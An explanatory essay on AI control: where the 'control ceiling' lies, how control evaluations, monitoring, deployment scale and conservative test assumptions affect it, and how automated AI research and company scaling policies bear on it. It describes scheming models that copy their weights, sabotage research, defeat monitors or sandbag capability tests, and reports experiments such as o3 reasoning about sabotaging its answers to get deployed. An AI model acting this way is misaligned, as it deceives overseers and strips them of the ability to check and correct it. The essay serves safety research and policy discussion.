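# At what capability level does AI control stop working, and when might AI reach it?

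## What is AI control, and why would it stop working at some level?

AI control means measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to defeat them. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, did much to establish the term in this sense, and Google DeepMind published its own plan for control in July 2026. They focus on AI companies, which increasingly run their models as agents that write code, launch experiments and do research on the companies' own computers, often with access that outsiders would never get. An agent working against the company might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, take over part of the data centre, or secretly spoil the research it was supposed to be doing. Control aims to get useful work out of such agents while making those outcomes very unlikely.

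Proponents of AI control do not expect it to work for every possible system. Above some level of capability, called the control ceiling, control measures would no longer keep the risk below an acceptable limit. People disagree about where the ceiling is, but its existence follows fairly directly from the kind of safety that control offers.

### Two lines of defence

Here, an AI system is aligned if it does not want to cause serious harm, and controlled if it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares control to a company guarding against spies. The company cannot be sure it has hired none, so it limits the damage that a few compromised employees could do.

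Scheming is the kind of misalignment that most worries control researchers. In *AI Control*, Shlegeris (2024) uses the word for AI systems that strategically pursue a long-term goal against human interests. A schemer behaves well now to get the chance to pursue that goal later, so developers can learn very little from its good behaviour. In Google DeepMind's plan, *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) judge that current models are neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, and they want control as a second layer of defence in case alignment fails in later models. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2025, Shlegeris said he would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of the chance of scheming below 5% by the time AI does most of the research inside AI companies. He also did not think that an estimate above 5% would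 stop them from using the systems, since a company may have more careless competitors.

For a scheming system to cause a catastrophe, both defences have to fail. Roughly,

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe, given scheming).

Alignment work lowers the chance that a model is scheming, and control lowers the chance that a scheming model gets past the control measures. If the first chance were 20%, say, and the second were 5%, the overall risk would be 1%.

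Developers can estimate the second factor by running a control evaluation, which tests whether the measures hold against the most harmful behaviour the model could produce. A team of people plays the part of the model, searches for the worst it could do, and works out how often this would lead to catastrophe. When such a test puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, Redwood thinks the true figure, if the model is scheming, is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the test may have failed.

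A control evaluation measures a model's abilities, not its motives. Redwood regards this as control's main advantage over alignment, because nobody can yet reliably infer a model's motives from its behaviour, while people do know something about measuring abilities. But if safety depends on a model being unable to do something, that safety ends once the model becomes able to do it.

Which models need controlling also depends on their capability. A trusted model is one that its developers judge too weak to plot against them, so they can use it to monitor stronger models. An untrusted model is capable enough that they cannot rule out that it is plotting. It may be well aligned, but nobody can show that it is. Developers trust a model because it is weak, so they are least able to vouch for the models they most want to use. The distinction comes from *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*.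 Redwood's usual example of a trusted model was GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

We need two more terms to estimate when AI might reach a given level of capability. A model's time horizon, a common measure of capability, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Takeoff speed is how fast capability rises once AI does much of the research that improves AI.

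### Useful before uncontrollable

The case for investing in control depends on the claim that the first AI systems that are both transformative and dangerous by default are reasonably likely to be controllable. Shlegeris and Greenblatt made this claim in 2024 on Daniel Filan's podcast, in the episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. A system is "transformative" if harnessing its labour would be a huge deal, and "dangerous by default" if it could cause enormous problems unless somebody took steps to prevent them. By "controllable" they mean that control could drastically reduce the risks of using the system, without necessarily making it safe.

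The claim is interesting only for systems that are both dangerous and useful. A system that poses no danger needs no control. If a system is dangerous but offers little, the right policy is to persuade everyone not to switch it on. Control is worthwhile for systems that would be worth running if someone could reduce the risk.

Redwood's written version defines usefulness more exactly. A system is transformatively useful if it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirty. The usefulness floor is the capability level at which this becomes possible. The claim is that this floor lies below the ceiling, and that between them is a controllable window in which developers could use AI systems they do not trust to work on building ones they can trust.

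Redwood argues that systems at the floor would be dangerous because of the abilities they would need for the jobs people would want them to do. These jobs include alignment research, finding and patching security holes, detecting rogue AI systems, and helping to enforce agreements between states. A system that could greatly speed up all of this would need broad knowledge, the ability to make and follow complicated plans, skill at writing software and reasoning about research, the ability to communicate, and some grasp of its own situation. Those abilities would also go a long way towards letting it survive and gain influence on its own. I see no easy way to make a system this useful without also making it dangerous, and Redwood does not claim to have one.

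The harder half of the claim is that such systems would still be controllable. Shlegeris's simplest reason for believing this is a comparison with human workers. Suppose a company had access to a huge amount of very cheap and possibly very fast human labour, but the workers might be deeply hostile to it. Their labour would be transformatively useful but dangerous by default, since humans have carried out many takeovers. But when Shlegeris and Greenblatt think through the tasks the company would assign, and what the workers would need to do to cause a catastrophe while being watched, the situation seems manageable to them.

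Shlegeris also said that this is "not a valid argument at all". It is an intuition, but he thinks its core holds up when one goes through the ways it might fail. Some of those ways are serious. In a scenario he described to Wiblin, a company with perhaps 1,000 research staff runs perhaps 100,000 copies of its newest model, each working about 16 times as fast as a person. That is 1,600 workers' worth of activity for every researcher. A worse problem is that ordinary security relies on traitors being rare. Shlegeris guesses that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a colleague who reviews a suspicious request is very probably honest. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the others probably are too. Phuong and colleagues make the same point, saying that fewer than 0.1% of employees are insider threats but that the share could be close to 100% among a company's AI agents. A company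 also cannot threaten a model with dismissal or prison.

Other differences favour the company. A developer determines almost everything that reaches a model, while human spies can go home and talk to each other and their handlers in private. Findings from testing one copy of a model at length also hold for the other copies, whereas Google would learn little about its other employees from unmasking one spy.

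I think the comparison still supports the claim that hostile workers of roughly human ability would use methods that humans can understand. Because of these differences, though, it gives no similar reassurance about the workers' number, speed or unity, and a control scheme could fail because of any of these even if no individual worker were cleverer than a good engineer. Redwood openly acknowledges in its written case how much judgement is involved. For every control technique its researchers have considered, there are conditions under which an untrusted model could defeat it. Their optimism comes mostly from having thought through many cases, which is evidence that outsiders cannot easily check.

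### Whether people can foresee the consequences

In the same passage of the interview, Greenblatt gives a condition that is more useful for locating a limit, because it specifies what the AI must be unable to do relative to humans. For control to work, he says, the AI must be unable to take actions that look fine to humans but have completely unrelated consequences that are extremely hard to predict. "Look fine" here means after detailed review over a long period, so a trick that only gets past a tired reviewer does not violate the condition. The AI may be smarter than people in some domains and weaker in others, as long as people can understand everything it does.

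If a system of about human ability proposes a harmful action, the action works by a mechanism that a competent person could follow, so a group of experts could find out what it would do, given weeks or months. The company will not have months for every action, and Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, treats this as a pair of practical problems: oversight may be too scarce to cover everything, or too slow to arrive in time. Both are problems of allocating oversight, and money and computing power help with both. Control evaluations are also informative at this level. If capable people with plenty of time look for a harmful strategy and cannot find one, that is some evidence that a system of similar ability, with less time and less freedom to experiment, would not find one either.

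Once a system is capable enough that some of its actions work by mechanisms no human would discover, extra review time stops helping, because reviewers could study an action for months and still see nothing wrong with it. Developers also can't block a strategy in advance if they can't imagine it. The evaluation stops being informative too, because the human team may miss a way past the safeguards that the system could find. An equally capable AI could help with the checking, but if nobody can vouch for that AI, it might side with the system it is checking, again by means too clever for humans to notice. Carlsmith calls relying on such help, in the case of superintelligent systems, "an extremely dicey game".

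Carlsmith distinguishes strategies that humans could not have devised from strategies that humans could not recognise as harmful while they are under way. Devising a plan is often harder than recognising that it is harmful, so a system could be somewhat better than any human at devising plans and still be controllable, as long as people could recognise the harmful ones. This is one reason to expect control to stop working a little above human level instead of exactly at it, though nobody knows how far above.

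Whether a "wildly superhuman" ability threatens control also depends on its domain. Redwood's example of a move that no human saw coming is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but superhuman skill at Go isn't dangerous. The domains where such an ability would wreck control are hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. Carlsmith warns that the abilities of AI systems will probably be uneven, so a system that is unremarkable in most respects might be far beyond human overseers in one of these domains.

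Redwood thinks the first transformatively useful systems are unlikely to be wildly superhuman, either in general or in a single dangerous skill. If a system were wildly superhuman across the board, a weaker predecessor would very probably have been transformatively useful already. A system with one wildly superhuman skill is harder to rule out, but dangerous skills seem to improve along with general ability, at least when developers don't train on them much more heavily than on everything else. The language models available when Redwood wrote, with GPT-4 still at the frontier, also had strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from a human's, though Redwood said this observation rested on few data points. The condition about training looks shaky to me for hacking, because hacking is closely related to programming, which developers train models on very heavily. Redwood lists this question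 among its main uncertainties about whether control is viable.

Redwood has a similar worry about opaque reasoning, which a model does internally without writing it out where overseers can read it. Redwood suggests that control might still work if some tasks required the equivalent of three months of human thought in this form, but not if they required a thousand years. In principle, a system could break control this way while each of its skills stayed near human level.

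Few control researchers dispute that control would stop working at some extreme level of capability. Phuong and colleagues expect it to become infeasible in the limit of vastly superintelligent AI, and see it as necessary for models at, or moderately above, human-level general capabilities. The main qualification is that the limit depends on the overseers as well as the system. Carlsmith thinks oversight could play an important role even with superintelligence if developers could build up trustworthy superhuman help from weaker or more specialised AI systems. *Option control* describes the idea that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one as "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious.

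*The Case Against AI Control Research* describes a failure that could happen below the ceiling. Suppose that control works, and a company's alignment team uses an early transformative system to work on aligning superintelligence. The system produces research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the results, so the error stays hidden and the company believes it has solved the problem. This can happen without the system scheming or getting past any control measure, because the failure is in people's ability to judge the work. Greenblatt's condition relies on the same ability, which may fail sooner for alignment research than for computer code.

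## What counts as control breaking down?

Control can succeed even when a model tries to cause a disaster. Redwood Research's proposed standard is that a scheming AI must not cause a catastrophe before its developers catch it. If a model tries to copy its weights out of the company and a monitor catches the attempt, control has worked. Redwood thinks the first such catch would show everyone a serious alignment problem and make the company far more likely to shut its systems down until it had a credible solution. The catch is less reassuring if the company just fixes the vulnerability and carries on, because the model or its successor then gets more attempts.

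AI control can "stop working" in at least four senses, which may happen at different levels of capability.

### Four kinds of failure

Control fails most directly when the system can cause a catastrophe despite its safeguards. This is a failure even if the system never tries to cause one and nobody has tested whether it could.

Tests can also show that a system is unsafe in a way nobody can fix. For example, the team playing the part of the model might find that the model could probably escape if it tried. If the team still gets through after the developers strengthen the control measures, the developers have to stop using the model, at least for that work.

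In other cases, the tests can no longer show whether the system is safe, because the model plans much better than the people imitating it or can hide its abilities. More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

Finally, developers may drop adequate measures because they are too expensive. In 2024 Redwood guessed that once AI assistance had doubled the pace of a company's work, keeping control would take perhaps 10% of the company's resources, though it warned that nobody could estimate this well before seriously trying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop, such as limits on what a system has permission to do. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris considers the case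 where AI surpasses human capabilities within five years. He thinks it more likely than not that no leading company would then follow a plan with clear evidence that it keeps catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

Greenblatt expects developers who do the job well to notice a problem before they trust a test that is wrong. Either their tests will show that the system is unsafe and they will find no fix, or they will realise that the tests have become uninformative. He thinks the unfixable result will probably come first, with developers able to keep ordinary uses of the model safe only by restricting it so heavily that it loses much of its value. Redwood's written case for control gives the same order, with no practical measures working at some capability level and models eventually becoming too powerful for anyone to evaluate the measures reliably.

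On this account, it is hard to distinguish a system that no measures can make safe from one whose safety measures are impractical, because nearly any system is safe if it does almost nothing. In practice, the difference is whether the company gives up using the system for that work or gives up the measures.

The worst case is a system that can cause a catastrophe while its tests indicate that it is safe. Developers can still stop, restrict the system or spend more on safeguards if tests correctly show that it is dangerous, or if they admit that they can't tell. After a false "safe" result, they give the system more access and run more copies of it, and they have no evidence to persuade anyone else to slow down. This mistake is also most likely with the models where it does the most harm, because a model skilled enough to mislead its testers is probably better than most at getting past other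 safeguards. Greenblatt's ordering is a prediction about careful developers, and it is much less reassuring about careless ones.

### The ceiling depends on more than the model

Let R be the probability that a scheming system causes a catastrophe before its developers catch it, over some stated period such as a year. R depends on the system's capability *c*, the control measures *M*, the access and tasks *A* that developers give the system, and the number of copies *N* that they run. If R rises with capability, the control ceiling is

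ceiling(*M*, *A*, *N*, *r*) = the highest *c* for which R(*c*, *M*, *A*, *N*) ≤ *r*,

where *r* is the highest value of R that the developers accept. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, since two systems of similar general ability can differ a lot in the skills that threaten control.

If developers accept a total probability *p* of catastrophe through scheming, and think the chance that the system is scheming is *s*, then *r*, the chance that a schemer would defeat their control measures, must be no higher than *p*/*s*. If *p* is 1% and *s* is 10%, measures that a schemer would defeat one time in ten are good enough. If the developers were certain that the system was scheming, they would need measures that it would defeat only one time in a hundred. Alignment research that lowers *s* therefore raises the ceiling on *r* even if the safeguards stay the same, while good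 evidence that a model is scheming lowers it immediately.

Better control measures raise the ceiling. With no measures, the ceiling is the level at which a system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, which is why Redwood treats ordinary tests for dangerous capabilities as a special case of control evaluations. The evaluation organisation METR, for instance, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could replicate and adapt on their own. A model that fails every such test because it lacks the capability needs no safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Most of a company's safeguards stop applying to a system once the company releases its weights, so the ceiling for such a system is probably close to the level with no measures.

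The same model can have different opportunities to undermine control depending on its access and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the relevant features of a deployment as how critical the systems the AI works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity.

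Imagine a company that accepts a 1% overall risk and puts the chance that its new model is scheming at 20%, so *r* is 5%. The numbers that follow are invented. In a narrow deployment, 1,000 copies of the model fix bugs in an internal tool. They have no internet connection, and people review every change before it takes effect. Suppose the developers would catch 49 attempts at catastrophe for each one that would succeed. The first attempt to succeed or be caught decides the outcome, so a scheming model would have a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding.

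In a broad deployment, the same model runs the company's AI research. Its copies write and launch their own experiments across the data centre, and reviewers see only a sample of the work before it runs. If the developers would now catch only three attempts for every one that succeeds, a scheming model's attempts would succeed one time in four.

| Deployment of the same model | R | Overall risk | Against the ceiling |
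|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2% | 0.4% | Below |
| Narrow, with ten times the copies and the same reviewers | 17% | 3.4% | Above |
| Broad | 25% | 5% | Above |

The middle row assumes that developers catch attempts in proportion to the review time they have for each copy. Ten times as many copies would then cut the 49 catches per success to about five, and the company would lose control even though it had given the model no new ability or access. The calculation also understates the risk, because it assumes that the model attacks at ordinary moments, whereas a competent schemer would wait for a good opportunity.

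A capability test would give the same score in every row of the table, so the company could not tell from the score alone whether it had control. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the general point that the minimum capabilities a system would need to undermine control depend on its deployment and the safeguards around it, and that they rise if oversight and safeguards improve. These might improve partly because some kinds of AI progress help people oversee other AI systems. The ceiling can therefore move while the frontier approaches it, and developers keep control as long as the frontier stays below it.

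Neither report gives a capability level at which control would fail. In 2025 there was no consensus on which combinations of capabilities would be enough, if any were. By February 2026 models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, but experts still did not agree on the combination or the level. The 2026 report adds that it is hard to say when the risk of a model undermining control would be high enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, it could be difficult to tell when a model had crossed it, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well. Both reports deal here with systems that actively undermine control, not with the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

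Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about what models can do, because the capabilities that suffice for control to break down depend on the safeguards, the access, the number of copies and the acceptable risk. Two experts who picture different deployments can therefore give different thresholds and both be right. Judgements that current systems fall short also go out of date. Both reports judged that the systems of their time could not bring about loss of control, the later one in February 2026. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system that people should monitor continuously, in case it could power agents that carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

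### Cautious tests put the ceiling lower

Nobody can observe R directly, so developers estimate it with a control evaluation. The estimate depends on what the testers assume about the model. In the same Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris says he has often assumed in his research that the model is always trying to defeat the measures, knows exactly what they are, can plan against them without visible reasoning, and can follow a single plan across all its copies. He thinks all of this could plausibly be true of some future model while control is still useful. These assumptions are useful because measures that hold against such a model will also hold against a less capable or less determined one. Cryptographers similarly design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key.

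The tests do not assume that the model can carry out any action, however difficult. In Redwood's first control experiments, an AI system wrote code with deliberately hidden flaws, and some of that code got past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often this happened and used the rate as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless. Shlegeris thinks planners cannot be fully conservative about everything, because then their only option would be not to build the system.

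A cautious test overestimates R for any model that falls short of the test's assumptions. If it does so at every capability level, the measured R reaches the accepted limit too early, so the measured ceiling is lower than the real one. Suppose a set of measures would work in practice up to level 8 on some capability scale, but would fail at level 6 against a model whose copies coordinated perfectly. Developers who assume perfect coordination will stop at level 6 or add measures they do not yet need.

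Shlegeris expects this gap to be largest for the earliest schemers, which may be too incompetent to do everything the tests assume. Those models could still pose the first catastrophic risks. Later schemers might fit the assumptions well, and even later ones would be far more powerful than the tests assume. To show how demanding the assumptions can become, he describes a study in which researchers needed a complicated numerical calculation on specialised chips to work out how often an ideal attacker would attack. He calls it "basically absurd" to think that the AI could solve the same problem in its head.

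Developers could get a higher measured ceiling by dropping an assumption, perhaps by arguing that copies of their model cannot coordinate. They would need evidence for this, which Shlegeris thinks is harder to get than evidence about whether the model can carry out a given attack. Testers usually measure a skill by training the model to use it, but the training may teach the model a skill it did not have. Planning against safeguards may also require only a few insights. Once a model has learned those in training, testers have no new ones left to check whether it can plan for itself.

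Shlegeris fears that if companies could rely on arguments like this, some would build misleading cases on purpose, and others would run many weak experiments and report only the few that looked reassuring. Regulators would also have to judge each company's own theory of what its model cannot do, whereas conservative assumptions would let them name a test procedure in advance and hold every company to it.

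The assumptions also have drawbacks. Some cheap measures probably work well against real models but would fail against a hypothetical perfect schemer, so a conservative test underrates them. Developers who follow the test strictly will spend more for the same real safety, which makes them more likely to drop the measures altogether. Shlegeris thinks that about half of control research should make the conservative assumptions. He favored them more a year earlier, but he no longer considers it very likely that companies will make the clear, checkable safety cases for which the assumptions are most useful. In *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Redwood proposed matching the test team's powers to what each generation of models can do. But they concluded that a convincing case for controlling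 superintelligent agents would need research breakthroughs.

Cautious assumptions do not guarantee that the measured ceiling is lower than the real one, because a team can assume a very capable opponent and still miss its best attack. Redwood assumes that the true risk is several times the measured one, which implies that missed attacks and other test failures outweigh the caution. Others have found similar weaknesses in AI testing generally. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluation methods, concluded that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concluded that the evaluations of the time were extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out a system's full ability.

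### Will anyone know when to stop?

Soon after Redwood made its case for control in 2024, a critic objected that a company relying on it would not know when to stop building stronger models. In the critic's scenario, the scaling team sees that control works for the current model and wants to train the next one. The safety team warns that nobody knows which model will be the first to beat the tests, and the scaling team asks to be told as soon as there is clear evidence. But the tests were supposed to provide that evidence, and they will keep giving reassuring results if a model has beaten them, so the company could pass the point where control stops working without noticing.

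This problem gets worse as models improve, even if the tests stay equally good. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe deployments and 10% of unsafe ones. While models are weak and only one deployment in 20 is unsafe, fewer than 1% of the deployments that pass will be unsafe. Once half of all deployments are unsafe, almost 10% of those that pass will be. If models can also fool the test half the time by then, about a third of the deployments that pass will be unsafe.

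Redwood's answer relies on developers being able to test a model's abilities more reliably than its motives, which is control's main advantage over alignment. To get some warning of future abilities, Redwood suggests extrapolating from smaller models, measuring related skills that are easier to bring out, and repeating the tests during training. Developers might test each time the effective computing power used in training has grown fourfold, and leave enough safety margin to last until the next test.

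If this works, the company should get some warning before it reaches the ceiling. Greenblatt imagines restrictions making a model less useful for a few kinds of work, then for more, until the company can use a stronger model for so little that it isn't worth training. This seems a fair reply to the technical part of the objection. But the company would experience the warning mostly as tighter limits on how it can use its models, and a company in a race has every reason to argue that those limits are unnecessary. It would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept, because otherwise it could respond to each warning by accepting a little more.

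The reply also relies on tests measuring what a model can do, but a scheming model might deliberately do badly if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. A low score is therefore ambiguous, much as good behaviour is, because it could come from a weak model or from a capable one hiding its abilities.

Experiments have found evidence of this kind of deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models score lower than usual on capability tests when researchers tell them that a high score would restrict their deployment. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment, and raised the possibility of sabotaging its own answers so that the company would deploy it. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators have designed tests to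 detect and reduce this behaviour, but early results show only partial success, and penalising it can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

These results come from artificial settings, and in some of them the researchers gave the model a reason to do badly. The 2026 report also notes that models showing such abilities in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or are detected by their testers. The experiments show that models sometimes underperform when they have a reason to, but not that any model has hidden an ability that could cause a catastrophe, although a model that hid one well would not appear in the results.

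Redwood's remedy is to train the model on the task before measuring its ability. Testers give the model good demonstrations, reward it for success, and see how far its performance rises. To keep hiding an ability, the model would have to resist this training, which Redwood thinks would be difficult for early transformatively useful systems. The experiments above don't refute this, because getting a model to score low is much easier than keeping its score low while people train it to score higher.

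The remedy works best when testers can recognise a good answer. They can check a software repair by running the software. But if the task is to find a subtle flaw in a safety argument, they may not know what the model's best work would look like, so they couldn't demonstrate or reward it. A scheming model might also never try its best answers during training, so testers would have none to reward. Opaque reasoning would make training harder still, because testers would have no written steps to guide. Redwood expects training to bring out the abilities of early transformatively useful systems reasonably well, but has "some serious concerns".

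A model's abilities are easier to test than its motives only while testers can still judge its best work. Nobody knows whether testers will become unable to do this before or after control measures fail. If it happens before, careful developers will have to stop at a capability level where the system may still be controllable, because they will have no way to show that it is.

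## Does automated AI research mark the ceiling, or only the level at which AI becomes useful?

Developers could prepare for the control ceiling more easily if a visible milestone showed they were near it. One candidate is the point at which AI can do AI research, which AI companies already watch for. They want to reach it because it could speed up the rest of their work, but their safety policies also treat it as a danger level. Whether it marks the ceiling depends on how capable an AI has to be to automate research.

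Greenblatt describes three kinds of system a control plan might have to handle. Engineer-level systems are about as clever as a decent software engineer but know far more and work quickly. They could speed up research and development about tenfold, but people would keep them from speeding it up further. Scientist-level systems outperform top human scientists at nearly everything. Greenblatt guesses they would still be somewhat less intelligent than those scientists in a deeper sense and would compensate in other ways, with some skills far beyond any human's. Slightly superhuman systems are a little smarter than any human.

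He thinks control will probably be breaking down by the time slightly superhuman systems arrive, unless it turns out to be quite easy or people implement and test it very well. He gave no odds of keeping control through any particular year, because he thinks they depend heavily on how much effort people put in.

On this account, companies will automate their research before they reach the ceiling. Engineer-level systems could do much of the coding and run many of the experiments, and scientist-level systems could do most of the rest. But automation could lower the ceiling, because it produces more work than people can review, gives AI agents access to the systems that oversee them, and brings stronger models sooner. If the ceiling fell far enough, a company could lose control just as it automated its research, even if its AI were no smarter than its staff.

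### More work than people can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much AI output people would have to supervise. It assumes that a company runs 10,000 AI agents around the clock, each producing about 1,000 tokens (roughly word-length pieces of text) a second. Together, the agents write nearly a trillion tokens a day. If 1,000 researchers each spend 40 hours a week reading this output at 250 words a minute, they get through an average of about 100 million words a day, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

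Lermen projects this gap forward from September 2026. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, by September 2030 they will write about a million times as much as the same researchers can read. The projection leaves out better algorithms, which would widen the gap.

Some of the assumptions are generous. The speed comes from an Nvidia report on its newest hardware running one model, and a fleet of 10,000 agents might be much slower. Agents also have to wait for experiments to finish, although Lermen expects companies to give the idle computing power to other agents. But Lermen seems right that the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because with a tenth as many agents working at a tenth of the speed, people could still read only 1% of the output.

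People may not need to read so much. Companies don't read everything their human employees write. Most of the tokens would be routine code, dead ends and intermediate reasoning, whereas control has to catch the few actions that could lead to a catastrophe. AI monitors could read everything and pass the most suspicious 0.01% to people.

Lermen accepts that companies will have to do something like this, but doubts that it will work well. People tend to stop double-checking an automated process after it has been right a few times. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning could have nothing to read if developers switch to opaque reasoning because it is more efficient. The monitoring AI also has to be reliable, and building a reliable AI is already one of the goals of alignment research. This last doubt overlooks trusted models, which don't depend on solving alignment. A trusted model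 might be too weak to understand what it reads, but the gap in ability would cause that problem even if a company ran only a few agents.

The estimate also doesn't identify a level of capability, because in Lermen's projection the gap grows a hundredfold in four years without the agents becoming more capable. A company could keep the gap small by running fewer copies of the agents, but running a huge number of copies is the main reason to automate research.

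### Access to their own oversight

An AI agent that does AI research works on the systems that train, test and monitor AI. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) described the resulting risks in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated once losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They think that misaligned agents could plausibly, by then, corrupt the training of later models, falsify safety experiments, weaken safeguards or use the company's computers for their own research.

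Automation therefore raises two of the factors that determine the risk, the agents' capability and their access. They have more access than almost any other deployment would give them. A company can keep its agents away from the code that monitors them, but then people have to maintain that code by hand while everything around it changes at the agents' pace.

Still, Clymer and colleagues do not treat this as the point where control fails. By then, they want companies to have safeguards that would hold against agents trying to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. They also want developers to understand the safety-critical details of their own training and testing, and not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. They call strong research ability a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready, and warn that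 most of these practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that reaches this level without them could already have AI too capable for it to control.

### Stronger models, sooner

Developers fit their control measures to a particular model and test them on it. When a stronger model replaces it, they have to do at least some of this work again. If AI speeds up research, they will have less time to do it.

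Redwood suggests repeating the tests whenever effective computing power has grown fourfold. Lermen combines the growth in hardware with the improvement in algorithms and finds that effective computing power doubles about every 3.7 months, which would mean testing about every seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, developers would have less than four months between tests, and if it were five times as fast, about six weeks. AI can do much of the testing, but people still have to decide whether to believe the results. How much research would actually speed up is a question about takeoff speed.

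Experts disagree widely about how far automation will go. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants agreed on two dangers of automated research: people would understand and oversee less of it, and have less time to react to its results. Participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, was possible and worth preparing for now, but they did not agree on how likely it was.

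Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might develop. AI might multiply researchers' productivity by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, until people hardly take part in the research or understand it. The same process might begin but stall, because each improvement takes more effort than the last one saved. Some tasks might resist automation and limit how much automating the others speeds up research. Or progress might be very fast but keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. In the last two cases, people would stay closely involved in research, so automation would lower the ceiling much less.

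A company may not be able to tell in advance which of these it is heading for. People who expect fast progress can blame a failure on the software tools around a model, which someone will soon fix, while people who expect slow progress can attribute a success to tasks that were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues also know of no benchmarks for the hardest research skills, which are coming up with ideas and setting the direction of research. Data on these skills might not appear until shortly before AI automates the whole research process.

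The most important disagreement at the workshop for the control ceiling was about whether an AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. Some participants thought it obvious that it would. Others expected it to need a lot of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, there could be a long period in which AI does nearly all AI research but is no better than people at other skills, such as persuasion. This is less reassuring inside an AI company than outside it, because AI research would exercise skills close to two of those that most threaten control, hacking and misrepresenting scientific results.

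### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) has the most detailed threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches double both its expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely.

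Doubling the rate of progress is demanding because it squares the yearly improvement. If computing power and algorithms normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security research and publish risk reports that outsiders review. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers also make a strong argument that their models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these wider recommendations unilaterally.

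The main reason given for the threshold is that fast progress in AI could lead to rapid progress in weapons, energy or robotics, and so upset the balance of power between states. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, addresses control more directly. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where the AI might be able to influence how developers train its successors and judge their safety.

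So under the policy, the control problem starts before AI can fully automate research. Once research is automated, the policy recommends the same kinds of measures as before, including monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the models' motives, but to a higher standard. It also warns that AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, so people would have to consider whether AI had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic comes close to saying here that the tests could become uninformative at this level, but it responds by asking for stronger evidence, so it evidently thinks developers might still be able to get some.

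OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous capabilities. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that new generations of model arrive five times as fast for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could take place before this condition was met. It also points out that the framework defines neither a generation nor "several months", and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5. It suggests that the company instead stop when the time horizon at a 50% success rate, as METR measures it, passes two months.

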